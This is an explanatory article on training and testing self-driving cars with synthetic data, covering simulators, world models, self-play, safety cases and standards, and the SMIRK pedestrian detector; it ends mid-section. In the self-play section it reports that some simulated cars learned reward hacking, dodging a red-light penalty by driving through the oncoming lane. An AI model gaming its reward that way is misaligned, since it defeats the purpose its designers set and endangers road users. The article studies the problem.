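# Self-driving cars trained on synthetic data: safety cases, regulation and liability

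## What does it mean to train a driving system on synthetic data?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software can take over the driving. Engineers write some of that software by hand, but much of it consists of neural networks, which learn from examples or from practice, so how the car drives depends on its training data. Developers used to collect most of this data on the road, in sensor-equipped cars with a person at the wheel. They now also use synthetic data, which is the output of a simulator or a generative model, not a recording from the road. For example, programmers can model a street and fill it with simulated traffic, or a generative model can produce video of an imaginary storm.

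Developers use synthetic data to train a driving system, which changes how it drives, and to test it, which produces evidence about how it already drives. They often use the same simulator for both. A flaw in the simulator can teach the car something false about the road during training, and can keep the developer from noticing the mistake during testing.

### The system and its limits

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated limits, with no human supervising while the system is active. SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report by the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, reserves the term ADS for levels 3 and above. With driver assistance, by contrast, the car steers, brakes or accelerates, but a human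 driver must keep supervising and stays responsible.

The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving system (ADS) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, including roads, speeds and weather. A robotaxi's ODD might include the surface streets of one city in rain, but not in snow. A claim that the robotaxi is safe applies only within its ODD.

A driving system can be modular or end-to-end. In a modular design, one component detects objects, another predicts where they will move, a third plans a path and a fourth turns the path into steering and pedal commands. Engineers can inspect each component separately, but the connections between them are fragile. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that a perception module may be optimized for detection scores that have little to do with good planning. An end-to-end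 system uses one trained network, or several trained jointly, to go from sensor data to a planned path or control commands. Most current end-to-end systems still have internal structure, such as a learned map of occupied space, but they count as end-to-end because training adjusts every part to improve the final driving.

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several United States cities, argues for fewer, larger networks in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). It opposes a pure end-to-end design because people struggle to see how such a network reached a decision. Its cars therefore have a separate validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

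In either design, the driving policy is the learned function that turns what the vehicle senses into what it does next. The policy's input determines what kind of synthetic data it can learn from. If the policy receives a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds, it can learn from simulated boxes moving on a map, but if it receives camera images, the synthetic data must include images.

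### Copying and practising

Imitation learning trains a driving policy to copy human drivers. A network receives sensor data recorded from a human-driven car and outputs an action, and training adjusts the network until its actions resemble the driver's. This works well for ordinary driving but badly once the car strays. Human drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so recordings contain few examples of recovering from such a drift, and a small error puts the car in a situation the recordings barely cover, where the next error is larger. Guan and colleagues recount an early remedy that used synthetic data, in which the developers of ChauffeurNet added artificial perturbations to the training examples so that they included recoveries too.

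Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, shifting it towards actions that bring a higher numerical reward. Developers must specify that reward, and the numbers they choose affect how the policy drives. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) gave their simulated cars a reward of 0.25 for reaching a waypoint and a penalty of C(1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle, where v is speed in metres per second and C is a number between 0 and 1 that differs from car to car. For a car with C = 1, the penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second is 2, which cancels the reward for eight waypoints. For a car with C = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2, less than the reward for one waypoint, so that car will drive more recklessly, as the researchers wanted some cars to do. Nobody could train a policy this way on a public road, because it has to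 crash to learn to avoid crashing.

Practice also requires surroundings that respond to the driving system, and tests fall into two kinds depending on whether they provide this. An open-loop test uses recorded or fixed scenes that do not respond. Waymo compares it to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves the same way whatever the car does. In a closed-loop test, the simulated surroundings do respond. According to NVIDIA, in its OmniDreams simulator the driving policy sends an action, the simulator works out the car's new position, a generative model produces the next few camera frames from that position, and the policy uses those frames to choose its next action. A policy that brakes too late in a closed-loop test therefore has to deal with the consequences, whereas in an open-loop test it may only score a little worse for departing from the path a human took.

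### Why developers want invented driving

Driving recordings contain the fewest examples of the events that matter most for safety. A fleet can log millions of uneventful kilometres and hardly ever capture a child running out between parked vans, and no developer may stage such scenes with real children. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PlusAI, a developer of self-driving trucks, gives this scarcity as its reason for training in simulation.

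*World Engine* (2026), a study of end-to-end driving, found that reinforcement learning on synthetic variations of scenes a policy had failed improved its handling of rare, dangerous scenes much more than doubling the recorded driving it imitated. The comparison was run in simulation on a public benchmark, so it is good evidence about how to learn from scarce data but weaker evidence about safety on the street.

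### Four sources, and how each goes wrong

The oldest source of synthetic data is the hand-built simulator. In the widely used simulator CARLA, programmers model the roads, vehicles and physics and write rules for the traffic. They know the exact position of every object, but the simulated people behave only as realistically as their scripts allow. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, tested a policy in CARLA and traced a fifth of its reported infractions to pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and ignored the car swerving to avoid them. Training could probably eliminate those collisions, but it would do so by fitting the policy to pedestrian behavior found mainly in CARLA.

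Reconstructed scenes start from a real drive. Software fits a three-dimensional model to the recorded data from cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It often uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs of colour. Developers can then move the viewpoint, shift a van or make a cyclist turn. *World Engine* does this on a large scale, finding recorded scenes in which the current driving policy would crash or leave the road, rebuilding them, varying the traffic with a learned model and training the policy on the results. *World Engine* also applied the method to a production driver-assistance system whose base model had learned from more than 80,000 hours of driving. Simulated collisions fell by up to 45.5 per cent across more than 10,000 test scenarios, and the system drove 200 kilometres on the road without a human having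 to take over. The fall in collisions was measured in simulation, which was also used for training, and 200 kilometres is far too short a drive to reveal much about crashes.

Reconstruction is limited to what the recording car's sensors captured along its route. When the simulated car takes a very different route, the simulated scene breaks down because there are too few observations to reconstruct it.

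World models get round this by generating the missing parts. A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will unfold, including in response to the vehicle's own actions, and its output is called generated data. Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model in February. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind that was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Engineers can control it with driving inputs, a layout of the road and its users, or a text prompt, and it produces both camera images and lidar data. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant.

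Waymo uses its simulator for both training and testing. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an inner loop in which the driving software is trained in simulation by reinforcement learning, with an automated critic assigning rewards and penalties. Waymo then tests the improved software in the simulator before release. The critic reviews tens of billions of simulated miles, compared with millions of road miles a week.

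The errors a world model can make are harder to spot than a badly drawn pedestrian, because the model has learned to produce images that look right. In a convincing video of a flooded street, the water may still move or reflect laser light in ways that real water doesn't. Waymo says that Genie's background knowledge lets it explore situations its fleet never directly observed, but the company has no fleet recordings of those situations to check the generated lidar data against.

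*TeraSim-World* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) combines a hand-built traffic simulation with generated video. The software can start from any location in the world. It fetches the public map and live traffic speeds for that location, simulates road users there, and adds dangerous behaviour, such as a driver running a red light, at rates adjusted using crash statistics. A language model describes local street-view photographs, and a video generator from NVIDIA turns the description and the simulated movements into footage for six cameras. In one example, the simulated car enters a simulated version of a real roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, even though another vehicle is already going around it.

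TeraSim-World shows that synthetic driving footage can be generated on request for almost any street. The researchers intend the data for both training and testing, and they present a set of sample clips. The six-camera clips are 57 frames long at 24 frames a second, or a little under two and a half seconds. The researchers report no driving policy trained on the clips, so whether the footage improves driving remains to be tested. They also leave closed-loop testing to future work.

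Self-play needs no recorded drivers, because copies of one policy share a simulated road and learn from dealing with one another. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes a later system of this type, explains the appeal: the traffic improves along with the policy, so training gets harder without anyone designing harder scenarios. The best-known demonstration is by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, most of them at Apple. In their simulator, Gigaflow, a single network with six million parameters controlled up to 150 road users at a time on variants of eight synthetic maps. Each road user had its own randomly weighted reward, so some were cautious and some ran red lights. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, and took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

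The policy then beat the previous best results on three outside benchmarks without having trained on any of them. On Waymax, whose scenes come from real Waymo recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged five of those collisions to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In a long run in Gigaflow itself, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. The researchers compared this with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. The two figures are not really comparable, because every other road user in the Gigaflow run was a copy of the same policy, with its settings turned towards safety, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances they used in training. They acknowledge that the work took place entirely in simulation and largely left out perceiving the world through sensors, and that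 claims about physical roads would have to wait for methods of transferring the policy.

Driving policies trained by self-play, among copies of themselves, can develop conventions that human drivers don't share. Sisask and colleagues, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, trained such policies on a detailed map of their own city, where they hope to use them. They staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car behind a yield line on a side road. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases, and hiding the yield lines from the cars changed the outcome only once. This works among copies of the same policy, but a human driver on the main road would keep going. At red lights, the penalty applied only to crossing a line in the car's own lane, and some cars learned to avoid it by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. Researchers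 call this reward hacking, which means that a policy earns the reward as written but defeats its purpose.

Scale may fix some of this, since Gigaflow's policy ran very few red lights and was about ten times the size of the Tartu policies and trained on much more driving. Other groups instead bring human driving back into training. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) adds a little recorded driving, and *SPACeR* (2025) rewards the policy for resembling a model of human traffic.

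### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves on the road. In the Tartu project's early experiments, the simulator put no limit on tyre grip, and the cars learned to take sharp bends at very high speeds. This worked in simulation, but a real car would have slid off the road. Sisask and colleagues added friction, so that a car entering a bend too fast now runs wide, and varied the amount from car to car. They also had to vary how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration. Without that variation, their policies made no meaningful progress even in another simulator, CARLA.

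Someone noticed the missing friction because the result looked absurd. Other assumptions can be wrong without producing an absurd result, such as how soon a pedestrian reacts, how often drivers yield, or what a wet road does to a lidar return. The policy learns all of them, and if the developer tests it in the same simulator, the test contains them too. For example, a car that relies on other drivers to brake will pass if the simulated drivers always brake. World models can add to this problem when several parts of a system share one. Waymo builds its driving software, its simulator and its critic on one underlying model, and NVIDIA has turned the network behind OmniDreams into a driving policy. Sharing a model saves effort and may well improve all the parts, but it can also introduce the same errors into each of them.

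Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) quotes two critics. "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" asked Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of such systems. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the United States road safety regulator, called it "the ultimate in hubris" to use simulated data both to build world models and to validate them. Waymo replied with its crash record over 127 million miles with no human driver. It has also written that no amount of simulation can replicate what its cars encounter when they are fully in charge. The crash record does address the criticism, because those miles were driven on real roads. But it offers the least evidence about rare events, which are the reason developers turned to simulation in the first place.

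A claim that a car trained on synthetic data is safe raises three questions. The first is what exactly the developer claims, for which system and in which operational design domain (ODD). Developers set this out in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The second is what counts as evidence, since the same assumptions may have shaped both the driving and the test. The third is who is responsible if the car hurts someone: the company that built the car, the one that trained the driving policy, or the one that supplied the simulated world.

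## What is a safety case, and what do the standards ask of training data?

Before a company removes the human driver from a car, it has to explain why it thinks the car is safe enough, usually in a safety case. UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024), which quotes this definition, traces the practice to British rules for chemical plants in the 1980s.

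### The parts of the argument

Suppose a company wants to argue that its robotaxi is safe around pedestrians at night. A small part of its safety case might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robotaxi's risk of hitting a pedestrian who is crossing the road at night is acceptably low. |
| Context | The surface streets of one city, at up to 50 km/h, in dry weather or rain. |
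| Strategy | Argue separately that the car sees the pedestrian early enough and that it then stops in time. |
| Sub-claims | (1) The car detects pedestrians at least 50 metres ahead. (2) It stops within 40 metres of detecting one. |
| Evidence | For (1), results on recorded night drives in the city. For (2), braking tests on a wet track. |
| Defeater | Few people in the recordings wear dark clothes, so the car may detect some pedestrians later than the results suggest. |

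A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. In argument templates for a British defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are only reasons to doubt it. The dark clothes are an undercutting defeater because nobody has checked whether the car can see people in dark coats. If the car missed someone 20 metres ahead in a test, that would be a rebutting defeater.

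The company could deal with the dark clothes by recording more night drives. Simulating pedestrians in dark coats would be quicker, but it would introduce a new defeater, namely that a simulated coat may reflect headlights differently from a real one.

Engineers often draw these arguments as diagrams. In Goal Structuring Notation, rectangles contain claims (called "goals"), parallelograms contain strategies, and circles contain pieces of evidence (called "solutions"). Arrows lead from the main goal at the top, through the strategies and smaller goals, to the solutions at the bottom. Claims-argument-evidence notation has much the same content, with an "argument" linking each claim to whatever supports it.

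Bloomfield and colleagues use a strict version of claims-argument-evidence that allows only five kinds of step. One, decomposition, splits a claim into parts, as the table does with seeing and stopping. Another, substitution, replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing. A developer who uses simulated tests as evidence about a real car is making a substitution. The safety case therefore needs a side claim, with its own evidence, that the simulated car is similar enough to the real one in the ways that matter.

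Safety arguments are usually inductive, which means the evidence makes the conclusion more likely without proving it. A car that has detected 10,000 pedestrians in a row may still miss the next one. Engineers in older fields can get more certainty from the design itself. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety cases in aviation, rail and nuclear power start from precise specifications and from components that always respond to the same input in the same way. Developers of a neural network instead train it without a full specification of its behaviour, then test it to find out what it does.

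Inductive arguments are vulnerable to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who write a safety case start from the conclusion that the car is safe, and they often work for a company that needs this to be true. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and argued that analysts should look for ways in which a system could be unsafe. Simulation leaves more room for this bias, because the developer chooses the scenarios and can keep generating the kind that its car handles well. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false, to find doubts that the writers missed.

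### Broken parts and working parts

Five standards and specifications guide most of this work. UL 4600 comes from the United States, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the other four.

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed brake sensor or a software bug. Engineers list the hazardous events a fault could cause and rate each one for severity (how badly it could hurt someone), exposure (how often the car is in that situation) and controllability (how easily a driver could prevent the harm). These ratings determine the event's Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements. An event gets a D only if it has the worst rating on all three scales, and lowering any one rating by a single class reduces it to a C. Many low-risk combinations get no level and are labelled QM, for ordinary quality management.

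*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assured the safety of its first level 3 system, an "eyes-off" feature for motorway traffic jams, and explains where ISO 26262 stops working well. ISO 26262 assumes that the specification is already safe and deals only with departures from it. If nobody wrote down that the car should slow for potholes, driving into one at full speed is not a malfunction. The standard also expects engineers to fix every error they find. That is impossible for a network that must, for example, detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and place each one to within a metre. Engineers can improve the network, but with enough testing they will always find cases where it fails.

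ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur when nothing has broken. For example, the camera may work and the software may run as written, but the network misses a pedestrian because the sun is low. The low sun is a triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes a weakness in the system. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developer knows about them. The developer must make the known unsafe scenarios less dangerous or less frequent, and search for unknown unsafe ones until it can argue that few remain.

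Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), at the chipmaker Qualcomm, compare ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. In their example, a driver-assistance feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The software mistakes an ordinary road for the motorway next to it and offers the feature to the driver, who accepts. Under ISO 26262, the hazard is rated only QM (quality management), and the researchers set no safety requirement because the driver is responsible. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard needs further assessment because it could injure someone and the driver might not be able to prevent it.

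Synthetic data can help find unknown unsafe scenarios, since a generative model can produce situations that no fleet has recorded. But *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that models steered towards danger may produce implausible scenes or repeat the same few kinds of danger. A thousand generated near-collisions may therefore reveal few new hazards if nearly all are versions of the same cut-in.

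According to Werling and colleagues, the biggest weakness of ISO 21448 is that it tells developers of level 3 systems and above to turn an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for each component, but is vague about how. They illustrate one way to connect the two. Suppose a car brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian, and that in 1,000 encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. The researchers estimate each sensor's probability of failure by adding 1 to its misses and dividing by 1,002, which gives p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002 and p₃ = 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two of them miss the same pedestrian is

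p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011,

or about 1 in 90,000. To reach the same estimate by testing only the complete car, BMW would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues assume they do in their first analysis, because a camera, a lidar and a radar work in different ways. The assumption is harder to defend if the developer trained the networks behind all three in one simulator. An error in how that simulator models people with umbrellas, for instance, could make all three networks miss the same pedestrian.

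### Standards for AI and for the whole vehicle

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in production vehicles. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for ISO to set detailed requirements. The document instead gives principles for building a safety argument for a particular project, along with a lifecycle for datasets. Werling and colleagues object that it assumes someone has already worked out the error rate each AI component must achieve, the step they found missing from ISO 21448. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, so it is likely to change.

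ISO/TS 5083:2025 covers the design and testing of a complete automated driving system (ADS). One of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems. Since ISO/PAS 8800 has no detailed requirements for how good the AI must be, a developer that uses the annex still has to set and justify its own targets for its networks.

UL 4600 is about the safety case itself. Wagner and Carlan describe it as a set of prompts of the form "Have you considered this?" that the developer must respond to. The current edition is the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). Its publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, announced in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) that this edition added self-driving trucks.

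The prompts include the effects of biased training data and inaccurate simulation models, so a developer that follows UL 4600 has to address both. A developer that excludes a difficult condition from the operational design domain (ODD) must still cover it in the safety case. In an example from UL (2023), a developer excludes snow but must still argue that the car can stop safely if unexpected snow falls during a trip, and that this will happen rarely enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. UL 4600 does not specify how much risk society should accept or who is liable for a crash, so a developer can respond to every prompt and still disagree with a regulator about whether the car is safe enough.

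All five documents are voluntary, but a law can refer to them. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the people who assess a manufacturer's safety work to be competent in ISO 26262 and an earlier version of ISO 21448. A manufacturer seeking approval therefore takes a risk if it ignores these two standards, even though the regulation allows other ways to comply.

### The life of a dataset

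*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), also from Qualcomm, applies the dataset lifecycle of ISO/PAS 8800 to self-driving. Developers write requirements for the data, design the dataset, build it by collecting or generating data and labelling it, and then verify, validate and maintain it. At each stage they consider nine properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality (whether the data is still current), traceability and verifiability. AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe, also proceeds in stages.

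The requirements for the data come from what the car must do and where it must do it. In the example of the motorway feature, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues require the network that checks the car's location to be equally accurate, to within 2 per cent, on urban, suburban and rural roads and on wet and dry ones. The developer could then require a minimum number of images of wet rural roads. Recorded images will also contain many things that nobody thought to ask for, such as puddles, reflections and the spray behind a lorry. A simulator adds spray only if someone has programmed it, and a generative model adds it only if it has learned to. Requirements for synthetic data therefore need to be more detailed, and the developer has to argue that they cover everything important.

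When designing the dataset, the developer decides how much data to record, how much to generate, and which data to keep back for testing. The test data has to be independent of the training data, or the network may score well by memorizing examples. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues cite a study of two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, in which the same places appeared in both the training and the test data. When the researchers separated the data by location, the measured performance of map-building networks fell significantly.

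Synthetic data can fail to be independent in less obvious ways. Two simulated streets may have different layouts but share the same 30 pedestrian models, the same rain and the same rules for when drivers brake. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues rate independence as "not applicable" to simulators because a simulator is not a fixed dataset. That is reasonable for the simulator itself, but a developer who uses it to make both a training set and a test set has to check what the two sets have in common. One precaution is to require some real test data, and the paper includes a sample requirement for at least 2,200 real-world frames.

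Synthetic data has its clearest advantage in labelling. People who label recorded images make mistakes, and the work is slow and expensive. A hand-built simulator produces exact labels, including the fraction of a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, which a human can only estimate.

The labels are less reliable when a learned model produces or alters the images. Some developers use image-translation networks to make simulated scenes look more realistic. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025), a study of synthetic driving images, points out that these networks may remove a pedestrian or shift a lane boundary unless they are constrained to preserve the content. The label would then mark a pedestrian who is no longer in the image, and training on it would teach the driving system to detect people who aren't there. Labels could also be wrong with a system such as TeraSim-World, which turns simulated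 movements into video, if the video doesn't follow the movements exactly. Developers therefore still have to check the labels against the generated images.

Verification checks that the dataset meets its written requirements. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues give the example of a requirement for at least 10,000 images, all labelled. A dataset of 11,000 images with 9,500 labelled fails, which shows that the labelling process missed 1,500 images. Synthetic data passes this kind of test easily, because a simulator can produce 10,000 labelled images overnight. But those images could all show almost the same scene, so an image count alone is a poor requirement for synthetic data. The developer also needs to measure variety, but *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* reports that there is still no standard way to measure how realistic generated data is or how well it covers rare events.

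Validation checks whether the dataset suits its purpose, and this is where synthetic data is hardest to defend. In the worked example from Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, engineers know that driving systems can mistake shadows for obstacles, so they generate scenes with difficult shadows and add them to the test data. A good result shows only that the system can handle simulated shadows, so the researchers go too far when they say that the results provide objective evidence that the system meets its safety requirements in extreme conditions. They also recommend using real recordings of the same problem, which would help show whether simulated and real shadows cause the same mistakes.

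Developers need to compare how the driving system itself behaves on matching real and synthetic scenes, because it isn't enough for the images to look realistic. *Quantifying Fidelity* notes that popular measures of visual similarity poorly predict how well a network will perform its task. A person may find a simulated wet road convincing while the network reacts to a texture detail that no real road has. ISO/PAS 34506 deals separately with the credibility of simulation used for testing.

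A developer that uses only recorded driving data still has to argue that the data is complete and representative. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues reviewed how well several public datasets and simulators document the nine properties. The simulators CARLA and LGSVL had explicit evidence of traceability and verifiability, because anyone can rerun a scenario and check the result, but only partial evidence of correctness, which is whether the data matches the real world. Three datasets of real driving, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, had explicit evidence of correctness. All five had only partial evidence of completeness and representativeness.

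The developer then has to maintain the dataset as the world changes, for example when a new kind of scooter becomes popular. Software in the car can help by detecting when the car's surroundings differ from the training data. If the training data is synthetic, this software may need real recordings for comparison, or it might treat every real street as unusual. The developer also has to record which version of the simulator or generative model made each scene, and with what settings, because an update could unintentionally change the data.

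Adding new data usually means retraining the network. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, point out that even fine-tuning changes a network's weights and so makes earlier validation obsolete. A developer that adds 5,000 simulated cyclists to its training data has to check again that the car still handles pedestrians. Ullrich and colleagues consider simulation a useful place to start these checks, but they argue that developers must then move gradually to real roads and correct both the driving system and the simulator as they find differences between the two settings.

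ISO/PAS 8800 fits some kinds of synthetic training poorly. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues describe its data guidance as applying to supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning. They don't mention reinforcement learning, where there may be no fixed dataset to label and verify. The Gigaflow policy, for example, generated its own experience during training. A developer could apply the lifecycle to the maps, traffic rules and reward that produced this experience, but would have to work out for itself what completeness or correctness means for them.

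ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on whether developers can trust the software tools they use to build AI, and a world model that generates training data is such a tool. But ISO states that the document has no specific guidelines for tools that use AI, so a developer has to justify its trust in the world model mostly from general principles.

### What Waymo has published

Waymo described its approach to safety cases in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). The paper sorts hazards into three layers: the design of the vehicle and its systems, how the vehicle drives, and how Waymo runs the service. It calls for Waymo to keep reassessing safety as its software and service change. It also proposes that reviewers assess the credibility of the safety case by checking whether the argument makes sense and whether the evidence is good enough to support it.

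The paper explains how to build a safety case but does not contain Waymo's own. It leaves out the full argument, the score the car must reach on each test and the complete results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the evidence supports the claims or which claims depend on simulation. The paper also came out almost three years before the Waymo World Model, so it doesn't explain how Waymo would justify training or testing on that model's output. Regulators may see more where the law requires a company to file its safety case.

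A complete safety case would reveal a lot about a car's design to competitors. Wagner and Carlan, who worked at the safety company Edge Case Research, published the first nine levels of their template argument because they think safety should be a condition for deploying a car, not a competitive advantage. But a template is easier to publish than a finished case because it contains no test results and doesn't disclose a particular car's weaknesses.

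### Paperwork

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that it was full of errors and missed the most important dangers. The people responsible for the safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as a box-ticking exercise.

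A robotaxi company with a hundred million uneventful miles could make the same mistake. Synthetic data adds to the danger because a company can easily fill a safety case with millions of perfectly labelled, repeatable simulated tests without showing that the simulation resembles real roads.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and having the organisations that operate the aircraft write them in-house. Wagner and Carlan propose "live" safety cases, which companies keep connected to data from their cars. Each important claim has a safety performance indicator, a measurement that would reveal if the claim had become false. For instance, the company with the night-time robotaxi could search its driving logs for pedestrians that its cars first detected less than 50 metres ahead. If there were too many, the company would have to investigate,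 and might have to take its cars off the road until it had fixed the problem.

A live safety case can also expose a bad simulator, because the company can compare how often its cars are late to detect pedestrians in simulation and on the road. This works well for events that happen every night, but much less well for rare events, because the company has too few real cases to compare.

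## How is the case built for a detector trained only on synthetic images?

The clearest public example is SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in an emergency. Its camera-based detector was trained entirely on simulated images. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published the detector's whole safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), along with the code and the images.

SMIRK is a driver-assistance system that runs only in Pro-SiVIC, a commercial vehicle simulator. The researchers warn against ever using it in a real car. Their industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, which may be one reason so few complete safety cases are public.

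### The six stages of AMLAS

Borg and colleagues followed the University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the six stages of AMLAS with the example of a network that detects stop signs.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Stop-sign example |
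|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, the component and the surroundings | Safety requirements for the component | Detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of video frames |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable targets for the network's performance and robustness | Score at least 0.90 on a standard detection measure, in set ranges of rain, fog and glare |
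| 3. Data | The network's targets | Data requirements; separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification | Remove German signs that British roads don't have; add synthetic images of heavy rain |
| 4. Training | The targets; the development and internal test data | A trained network, a log of design decisions and internal test results | Choose the candidate with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms |
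| 5. Verification | The trained network, its targets and the verification data | Independent test results, sometimes with mathematical proofs | Find out how much fog makes the network fall below 0.90 |
| 6. Deployment | The verified network; the system's safety requirements and description | Test results from the complete system | Repeat the tests after compressing the network to fit the car's computer |

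Each stage also has a template for its part of the argument, and the developer fills in the template with the documents from that stage. If a result is bad, the developer returns to an earlier stage. AMLAS is mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples, as SMIRK's detector did.

The 2021 version that Borg and colleagues used requires 34 documents and datasets. The 2025 version adds requirements to the last stage. The developer must record its assumptions about the hardware and surroundings in which the network will run, check them before deployment, and monitor whether they stay true.

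### One pedestrian on a country road

When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to its detector, a version of the widely used YOLO network. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. SMIRK brakes at full power if the detection passes both checks.

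The operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately narrow. It covers single-lane country roads with clear markings and green fields on either side, in clear daylight with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

In the scoping stage, the team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, but the driver could still brake. It might also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the researchers call ghost braking. That could be fatal too, for example if another vehicle hits the car from behind, and the driver could do almost nothing to prevent it.

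The team then set numerical targets. The detector must find at least 93 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres and miss no more than 7 per cent within 50 metres. It may produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images. In 99 per cent of five-image sequences, it must miss the pedestrian no more than once. It must also locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres and process at least ten images a second.

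Most of these numbers are adapted from earlier research, and the 93 per cent comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that the target worked for SMIRK but didn't derive it from an acceptable number of injuries. Paterson and colleagues suggest starting from how many stop signs a careful human driver would miss per 1,000 miles, then working out how often the network may fail. They acknowledge that how to set precise targets remains an open question.

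### Eight people and five shapes

For the data stage, the team scripted 616 scenes for each of eight simulated people, or 4,928 in total. The people cross the road at different angles, speeds and distances, or move along it, while the car stands still. Another 100 scenes show a simple shape, such as a cone or a cube, crossing the road.

The developers trained the detector on three of the people (a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual) and one shape, the cylinder. They tested it on 139,526 images of two other people, cones and spheres. Engineers from a different company then verified it on 208,884 images of a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids.

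No simulated person appears in more than one dataset, but all three datasets share the same kind of road, fields, sunlight and 616 scripts. Paterson and colleagues say that verification data should be deliberately difficult, but SMIRK's verification data shows new people in the same kind of surroundings as the training data.

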